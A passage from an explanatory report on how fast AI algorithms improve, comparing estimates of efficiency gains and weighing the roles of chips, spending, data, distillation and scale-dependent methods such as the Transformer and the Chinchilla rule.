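| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model of loss | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model of time horizons | 3 | 2–40 |
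| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model of test scores | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Catch-up, mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | Least compute for a fixed score | 16 (median) | 2–30,000 for single scores |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | All training | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges mean different things. Ho's expresses personal confidence, the range for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines statistical intervals from three model families, and Scher's is the spread of the fitted lines. Scher forecast twentyfold catch-up progress over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

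### Why the estimates differ

*Pre-training* is the main training run on ordinary text. *Post-training* is the further training that turns the result into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length before answering. The threefold estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* excludes post-training, and its data end in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. The other estimates for language models capture some of the gains from post-training, but companies publish so little about the compute they use for it that nobody has a reliable trend. Ho's review has only one yearly figure for post-training, a threefold gain estimated by Anthropic, which calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning. The evidence on single steps is better. For instance, early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly tenfold on difficult science and mathematics tests.

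Training compute is also a worse measure of cost for reasoning models, because they produce long chains of intermediate text, which moves some of the expense from training to inference. Shah notes that a reasoning model can match an older model's score with much less training compute and still cost more to use. Scher replies that reasoning training is a real advance, like earlier changes in architecture, but accepts that the comparison may be unfair when two models use very different amounts of inference compute.

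Even for pre-training, researchers need to know how much compute a model used, and the companies with the best models rarely disclose it. Leaving out models for lack of this information can shift the estimates. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level of performance earlier and, Scher thinks, plausibly with less compute, but the analysis excludes it because its compute is too uncertain. With o1 included, Grok 3 might not have counted as a record, and the fall in compute at that level would look slower. Shah would usually expect missing models to make the fall look slower than it was, so it is unclear whether better disclosure would raise or lower the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies among the biggest unknowns in the field, and say that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

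Developers choose how much compute and data to use, and their choices may depend on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines how this affects estimates from the formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Suppose the developers with the best methods also have the most data. Their models have a lower loss partly because of those methods, but the fit attributes the whole difference to data. It therefore overestimates β and, since d is βd divided by β, underestimates progress.

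The error can also go the other way. A developer with excellent methods may already be ahead with a modest amount of data and see no reason to buy more, while a weaker rival tries to compensate with a huge dataset. The fit then underestimates how much data helps and overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the original study, with a true gain of 45% a year. When data and the quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, the fit estimated the gain at 16.5%. At a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93%. He warns that the exact figures depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

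Some evidence suggests that the published estimate is too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed and vary only the data put β at about 0.37. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put it at about 0.04 and attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. If the gap is instead entirely due to selection bias, the estimated growth rate is about nine times too high. Because the growth rate is an exponent, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to the ninth root of 3, or 1.13-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

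*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* largely avoids this problem in its estimate of k, because it compares models within families that share the same methods. But it has only three such families, and they give different estimates. Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, which would be expensive at the scale of current models.

Another problem is that a model's test score can rise by more than its general ability if its developer trains it on material that closely resembles a popular test, or if the test questions leak into the training text. Both are more likely for recent models, which makes progress look faster, especially in Scher's analysis, where a small model that does unusually well on the tests can set a record. Ho thinks correcting for this should lower the estimates only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to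 other tasks. Loss on ordinary text is harder to improve in this way, but MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* quotes Ho as saying that it does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Researchers can also make loss look better by choosing favourable ways to measure it, although according to the 2024 study, the fall in its data is too large for that to explain.

### What survives the objections

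The case for rapid progress does not depend on any one statistical model. Ho argues that different methods are unlikely to all point to a gain of several times a year by coincidence, and that figures from AI companies agree. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the studies come from Epoch AI or use its compute estimates, so a single error could affect them all. The reruns and the comparison at equal compute are more independent, because they don't fit a trend to hundreds of different models.

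They are also hard to reconcile with the slowest reading of Whitfill's argument, in which methods improved by only 1.13-fold a year. At that rate, better methods would have cut the compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of just 2.4 between 2019 and 2026, and hardware would have to explain a factor of nearly 300 in the 700-fold fall in training time. The advantage of gpt-oss-20b over GPT-3 would be equivalent to less than a doubling of compute, whereas Epoch AI's estimate implies at least a 30-fold increase. Whitfill also found a bug in the original study's code, but Ho reports that correcting it changed the numbers very little.

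The evidence therefore most directly supports a rate of two- to fivefold a year, at least for reaching older levels of performance with general-purpose training. Ho's tenfold rate is plausible once post-training is included, but nobody has measured it well. Rates of sixteenfold and above describe how fast followers catch up, and part of that speed may come from distillation and training aimed at the tests.

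## How much of AI's progress came from chips, spending and algorithms?

Developers have increased the training compute of the largest language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Algorithms that improve two- to fivefold a year match this growth only at the top of that range. But most of the extra compute came from larger budgets, and algorithms have improved much faster than chips.

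### Where the compute came from

Between 2023 and 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI estimated this from the sales and prices of 24 chips. For each quarter, it divided the total peak performance of the chips sold by the total buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

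A chip's specification sheet lists its peak performance, but speed in practice also depends on memory, network connections and software, so the true gain could be larger or smaller than the gain in peak performance. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

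What a chip costs also depends on who is buying. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI's comparison favors Google because it uses Google's cost of obtaining its own chips but the price that customers pay Nvidia, which includes a large profit.

Over a longer period the gains from better chips look smaller still. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that since 2010 compute per dollar has improved 1.35-fold a year, while training compute has grown about fourfold a year. It concludes that this growth came mainly from investment in more chips. The newer figures are consistent with that. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in compute per dollar gives 5.2, close to the observed growth in compute.

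Some of this money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute since 2018 into the number of chips (1.69-fold a year), training time (1.53-fold) and chip speed (1.41-fold). By this count, chip numbers account for about 40% of the growth, training time for a third, and chip speed for the rest. Faster chips usually cost more, so performance per dollar rises more slowly than chip speed. The GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, but it costs 5.5 times as much, so it delivers only about 37 times the performance per dollar.

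Training runs can't keep getting longer, because better chips and methods appear during a long run and eventually a developer would do better to start later and use them. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months. It estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

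Spending growth has limits too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $6 billion in two years and $21 billion in three. If revenue doesn't justify such sums, progress is likely to depend more on algorithms, according to the report.

### The split on a log scale

Compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply to give effective compute, so their shares of its growth have to come from logarithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year and training compute fivefold, then

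algorithms' share = ln(g) / (ln(g) + ln(5))

With g = 3, this is 1.10 / (1.10 + 1.61), or 41%. The same calculation works for each part of the compute growth. Dividing the fivefold growth by 1.49 for better chips and 1.4 for longer runs leaves a factor of 2.4 for other spending, mostly on using more chips at once.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share if g = 3 | Share if g = 6 | Share if g = 10 |
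|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips per dollar | 1.49 | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| Other spending | 2.4 | 32% | 26% | 22% |
| Algorithms | g | 41% | 53% | 59% |
| Growth of effective compute | | 15-fold | 30-fold | 50-fold |

Some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding, and the rates cover slightly different periods. Longer runs also count as spending because they occupy the chips for longer.

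In this table, better algorithms contribute three to six times as much as better chips. Even if g were only 2, they would contribute 1.7 times as much. They contribute more than the whole growth of compute only if g exceeds 5. Algorithms account for 30% to 50% of the growth if g is between 2 and 5, and for a clear majority if it is 10, a guess that includes post-training.

The share of progress that comes from algorithms also depends on how fast compute grows. If training runs stopped getting longer and developers didn't compensate, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the share of algorithms at g = 3 would rise from 41% to 46% even if research didn't speed up. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, based on multiplying hardware gains of 1.5-fold, investment growth of 2.5-fold and algorithmic gains, and describes this estimate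 as conservative.

In the early years of deep learning, compute contributed more than algorithms by a wider margin. Hernandez and Brown estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose 25-fold from 2012 to 2018, which on a log scale was only 20% of the growth in effective compute. They were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had mattered more, because that estimate was conservative and efficiency on entirely new capabilities might have risen 100-fold or more. Even a 100-fold rise would bring the share of algorithms to only 27%.

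### Dividing up the gains in image recognition

Shares of effective compute do not directly show how much each input improved a model's results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, divided up the results themselves. They collected about a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet, took no more than three from any paper, and recorded each one's accuracy, training compute, number of training images and year. They left out later re-implementations of older models, because these might benefit from newer software. The formula they fitted is

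accuracy = σ(0.889 + 0.159t + 0.154 ln C) × σ(1.783 + 0.019t + 0.063 ln D)

Here t is the number of years since 2012, and C and D are the amounts of compute and images as multiples of what AlexNet used. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies two terms, plentiful compute can't fully make up for a shortage of data. For AlexNet, t and both logarithms are 0, so the formula gives an accuracy of 61%, close to the actual 63%.

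A year of better methods adds 0.159 to the compute term, the same as multiplying compute by 2.8 (0.154 × ln 2.8 ≈ 0.159). At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed result halves about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, the average halving time was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. A nine-month halving time is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.5 each year, though anything from 1.4 to about 10 is plausible. Methods for getting more out of each image improved so slowly that Erdil and Besiroglu could not distinguish the rate from zero.

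Erdil and Besiroglu divided the gain in accuracy between two models among inputs such as compute and better methods. The amount credited to compute depends on whether AlexNet is given more compute before or after better methods, so they calculated each input's contribution in every possible order and took the average, known as its Shapley value.

| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
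| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | None |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the overall progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. Algorithms mattered most in the early years and compute in the later ones. These figures are uncertain because the dataset is small. Several quite different versions of the formula fitted about equally well. More than half of the models used the same set of images, so there is little evidence about the effect of data.

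The study also found that the rate depends on the target. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks. Early methods could barely reach 88% with any amount of compute, so almost any later method appears to save an enormous amount. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, an easy target, which may be one reason they found a longer halving time of 16 months.

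### Had algorithms overtaken scaling?

People in online forums argued about the nine-month figure. One side compared it with an estimate that the compute of the largest models doubled every ten months, and concluded that algorithms were now improving slightly faster than compute was growing. They added that language models had recently improved a great deal through better prompting and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. They estimated that the Chinchilla rule alone was worth a factor of four or more.

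The other side replied that training compute was doubling every five to six months, while algorithmic efficiency in language models was doubling about every eight months. It therefore credited compute with about two-thirds of the gains from 2014 to 2023. For those doubling times, the log-scale formula gives a slightly lower share of 57% to 62%. After correcting the faulty Chinchilla constants, it estimated that the rule was worth a factor of only 1.6 to 2. It accepted that its two-thirds estimate left out post-training, and that compute and algorithms might have contributed about equally once post-training was included.

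Participants also disagreed about what counts as an algorithm. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers train smaller models on more data. This raises algorithmic efficiency under the usual definition because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss, though some participants saw it as just another form of scaling.

A larger study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attributes much more of the progress to compute, with training compute explaining 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. It compares 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and separates the effects of compute, release date and developer. Methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, while the compute of the best-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. On a log scale, the shared methods account for 19% of that combined growth.

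The 5,000-fold increase in compute depends on which models the study compares. It is measured from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so it includes the difference between the two companies' budgets. If compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have risen only about 17-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, and the shared methods would account for 42% of the growth. The 7.5-fold gain from those methods equals slightly more than threefold a year, in line with other estimates. The same data also show how much algorithms matter below the frontier. The compute needed for a fixed, low score fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

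GPT-4.5 is also an unusual endpoint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI probably trained its successor, GPT-5, with less compute, yet GPT-5 scores higher on several tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Better methods more than made up for the smaller training run. But GPT-5 can also use a lot of compute on a single answer, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

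The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many tests into a single number. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning models use extra compute in both training and answering, so we can't tell from the faster rise in the ECI how much of the progress came from algorithms.

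### The falling price of a fixed capability

Algorithmic progress can benefit customers by making an existing capability cheaper to use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running each model on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by token prices at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. Among the remaining models, the price of a given score fell an estimated 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the researchers could not rule out that prices had risen.

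Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already sell at close to the cost of the chips, so competition affects their prices less. Their prices fell 4.6-fold on the science test and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices left factors of 3.2 (90% interval about 1.5 to 7) for science and 3.3 (about 1.4 to 8) for mathematics. The newer hardware figure of 1.49 gives 3.1 for both.

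The threefold gain holds only for the models that offered the best value. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted factor on the science test was 0.85, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7, so there was no clear progress. They suggest that many developers had goals other than a low price on these tests, such as faster answers.

The threefold rate also measures savings in running models, which can differ from savings in training them. A developer can cut running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which may raise the compute used in training. So the rate's agreement with the threefold estimates for training does not independently confirm them.

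The cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger or used far more tokens. Among the best-value models, improvement on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast when price was held constant.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices across the market as a whole. The study used 21,024 list prices and 4,605 test scores to estimate how price relates to capability, then tracked the price of a constant level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini went on sale. Prices at constant capability did not fall between January and July 2026.

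A 40% fall in price is a factor of 1.7. Dividing by 1.49 for better chips leaves 1.1-fold a year for algorithms, competition and everything else. This is a rough calculation, since list prices include profits and sellers need not pass on their savings. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest ways to reach a score, while Zhu covered models at every price, including expensive ones that few customers would choose on value alone. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, because newer models may use more tokens per task and the only token counts available came from a single set of measurements in mid-2026.

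### What a low estimate does to a forecast

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can move a forecast by years. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast based on "biological anchors". She used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much training compute a transformative AI system would need, and projected when someone could afford it. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed, which brings that date forward.

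Cotra started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found and assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be half as fast, which gives a halving time of 32 months, or a g of only 1.3. Researchers can test an idea directly on ImageNet and see at once whether it helped, but nobody can yet run such a test for transformative AI.

Suppose the requirement is a million times the effective compute of today's largest run, and training compute doubles every year. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by g = 1.3 a year, it grows 2.6-fold annually and the wait is 14.5 years. At g = 3, it grows sixfold and the wait is 7.7 years. If training compute grew fivefold a year instead, the waits would be 7.4 and 5.1 years. A low estimate of g therefore adds the most delay to forecasts in which spending growth slows.

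Cotra had good reason to be cautious, because gains on one popular test may not carry over to other tasks. But her adjustment was a guess, and most later estimates for language models, which perform a much wider range of tasks, are well above 1.3-fold a year. Even at twofold a year, the low end of the best-supported range, the 14.5-year wait would fall to 10 years.

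## Do algorithmic gains survive without more compute?

Forecasts such as Cotra's treat better algorithms and higher spending as separate, so they assume that algorithmic efficiency would still rise g-fold a year if training compute stopped growing. That is reasonable if a new method saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size. If it saves a larger proportion in larger runs, part of the measured growth in efficiency came from the growth of compute and would stop if compute stopped growing.

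On the graph of capability against training compute, the old and new lines are parallel in the first case, and the new line is steeper in the second. The table compares a method that always halves the compute needed with one whose gain doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute.

| Compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Gain if the lines are parallel | Gain if the new line is steeper |
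|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 2 |
| 10²² | 2 | 4 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 8 |

The steeper line crosses the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and in smaller runs the new method is worse than the old. A developer that adopts it at 10²⁰ FLOP gets a gain of 2, which stays at 2 if compute is fixed but rises to 8 if the developer later scales up to 10²⁴ FLOP, without any further invention. A method whose gain grows with compute in this way is a *scale-dependent innovation*.

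### Taking a modern model apart

The statistical study behind the threefold yearly estimate implied a total gain of 22,000-fold but did not identify the methods responsible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to account for that gain through experiments. The researchers, most of them at MIT, started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, a form of ablation, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

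Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The largest of these gains, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. A better optimiser gave a gain of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies) 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5%.

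The gains were also smaller in combination. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reversing four of the changes at once. Multiplying the four separate gains gives 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. The 1.33 estimate comes from fitted lines, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7.

They then went back further, to the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Multiplying the separate gains from the LSTM to the modern Transformer gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured overall gain was 7.9. The researchers suggest that an old component may do worse in a modern model than it did in its original setting.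 If so, removing components one by one would make each look more valuable than it was.

The total gain at this scale rises to about 76-fold after adding rough estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and a design called mixture of experts. That is still nearly 300 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

### Two changes that grow with scale

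To see whether larger runs would close the gap, the researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The larger exponent means that the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Setting the two formulas equal shows that this gain grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the changes since 2017 shifted the line without making it much steeper.

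The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on parameters, but the Chinchilla paper found that parameters and data should grow together. With 10²³ FLOP, the older advice gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens.

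*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives a formula for how much compute developers save by switching from the older scaling rule to Chinchilla's. The two rules give similar results at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the gain there is only about 1.2×, but it rises to 3.4× at 10²² and 7.3× at 10²³. The formula uses the Chinchilla paper's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be faulty. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, those constants give a gain of 3.7×, while the refitted ones give about 2.4×. The formula also assumes that developers had followed the older rule, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

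The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is 2.1-fold a year, and 6.5 times smaller than the gain the researchers set out to explain. Better data, an error in the slopes, or many small innovations that the study left out might explain the difference. Fogelson, one of the researchers, stressed in an online discussion that they do not claim data must explain the difference.

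For small models, better algorithms show no clear advantage over better hardware. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a total gain from algorithms of perhaps 20-fold. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, would give 32-fold in a decade. Compute per dollar has improved 1.35-fold a year since 2010, which compounds to about 20-fold in ten years, roughly the same as the gain from algorithms.

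### The rate depends on the baseline

If gains grow with compute, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, even for one series of models. Suppose a developer settles on a Transformer with a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token, and trains the same design every year with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that the design's gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over a dense Transformer, in which every part processes every token, would stay at 2. Starting from the 2023 total, the two measurements would run as follows:

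| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,360 | 2 |
| 2 | 5,500 | 2 |
| 3 | 8,900 | 2 |
| 4 | 14,600 | 2 |

Both columns are correct, but the developer has not improved its methods in any of these years. A study that uses an old baseline would still report rapid algorithmic progress. Studies that track progress by date can make this error because the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period, so later models were also larger.

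The constant factor of 2 is doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from a mixture of experts grows with compute. One estimated a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. If these studies are right, the 88% figure understates how much scale dependence matters.

Forethought, a research organisation, also estimated how fast algorithms would have improved with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Between 2017 and 2025 the gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, so efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. These figures come from an earlier version of the MIT study, but the current version's fitted lines give a similar gain at that scale. A developer would need 3.6 years to make up a tenfold gap in compute at the slower rate and 1.9 years at the faster one. Even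 the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer, so a developer with fixed compute could not count on it every year.

### How far the experiments reach

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Predicting results at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means extending the lines to about 65,000 times as much compute. The models were also very weak. A loss of 4.4 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 80 equally likely tokens. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called a similar extrapolation in an earlier version heroic and noted that the degree of scale dependence might itself change with scale.

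Small errors in the slopes also have large effects. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, and the lines still match the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranges from 17 to more than 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much more reliable than the total of 3,360.

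The LSTM's slope is less certain than the Transformer's because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. The MIT team tuned both designs and tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse, but better settings might still make the LSTM's slope steeper and shrink the gain. A 2021 study of speech models found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, while other studies comparing architectures or optimisers found little difference.

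The experiments leave out post-training. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, and small models reach their limit sooner, so Forethought thinks the gains probably depend on scale. But nobody has published a measurement of how the gains grow with compute.

### Methods that only large models need

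*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations by whether they help at small scale. In an article about the work for Epoch AI, team member Henry Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs to keep track of earlier tokens. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models with memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. Developers later used it in much larger models, such as Google's PaLM, where memory was scarce. Layer normalisation, by contrast, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, had already sped up the far smaller networks of 2016 and is still in use.

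The team tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation and two other methods that work at any scale together cut compute by a factor of 3.5, while multi-query attention did not reduce training compute. Other studies estimate that the Transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain with large amounts of compute. Josephson estimates that methods that need scale account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

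The team used only one model size, so its classification rests mostly on published accounts of which methods large models use. The classification also groups together two kinds of dependence on scale. The Transformer saves a larger share of FLOP as models grow, while multi-query attention saves memory and makes large models easier to run. A developer with fixed compute would miss the Transformer's growing savings and might have little use for multi-query attention.

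### Better data

Better data could also explain the rapid gains, and may depend less on training compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, similar to those in the tests. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply data to AI developers, each had revenue of about $1 billion.

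Millidge relied mostly on experience in the field and called the case "theoretically just vibes". He suggested testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with equal compute. In June 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, noting that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasoned that rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy private training tricks that way, so data must drive most progress. This evidence is indirect, since published methods could also explain the short lag.

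That September, Patel and Han ran an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed and reported it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests rather than on loss, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

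The two gains overlap, however. Multiplied together, they would give a 44-fold gain, but moving from the 2019 model and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han describe the effects as mostly independent because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute efficiency, and most combinations of model and data were trained only once.

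These results do not contradict the MIT study. Patel and Han started in 2019, after the move from LSTMs to Transformers, while the MIT team kept the data fixed and so could not detect gains from better data. At small scale, neither experiment found large gains from recent changes to models. In Patel and Han's experiment, model recipes improved 1.24-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates about 30% a year after separating out data, distillation and several other sources of progress. Both rates are below the 1.35- to 1.49-fold yearly improvement in computation per dollar, so without better data or larger runs, algorithms might have improved more slowly than chips.

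Gains from data may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has room only for the best text, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it. Forethought cites a study, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which filtering helped when compute was low but did harm when there was enough compute. The tests, which were multiple-choice questions in English, also favoured some kinds of data. The Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse on them than the 2019 dataset, although it might have been better for other tasks.

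Better data can also require more compute. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to turn compute into data, because a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times before developers train it on the successful attempts. A company could improve its models this way without a larger pre-training run, but it would still need more chips. Examples written by human experts need little compute, but companies have to pay for new ones for each skill.

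### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation can make a small model, the student, look far more efficient than the process that produced it, which includes training a larger model as its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. If we treat the two as equally capable and leave out the compute used to train BERT, the gain is 33-fold.

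A full accounting divides the teacher's compute among all the students that learn from it:

gain = compute needed without a teacher / (student's compute + teacher's compute / number of students)

If BERT took 100 units of compute and each student takes 3, the gain depends on the number of students:

| Students per teacher | Compute per student, including its share of the teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|
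| 1 | 103 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 13 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 25 |
| Teacher not counted | 3 | 33 |

Training BERT and distilling it into one student takes slightly more compute than training BERT alone. Leaving out the teacher's compute makes sense for a company that already has a teacher and wants to know how much compute the next small model will take, but it is misleading as evidence of what developers could achieve without large training runs.

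Ho notes that when a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, or trained on data the larger one wrote, the usual estimates of training compute count only the smaller model. This omission affects large companies as well as their imitators. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that the major companies routinely use their biggest models to train smaller, cheaper ones. But distillation cannot fully explain rapid progress, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast rates.

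### Comparing one year's model with the next

AI companies probably don't measure their progress against an LSTM. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers whether automated researchers could keep improving AI rapidly with a fixed stock of chips. He guesses that companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods, and shows with invented numbers how much this would overstate progress at fixed compute:

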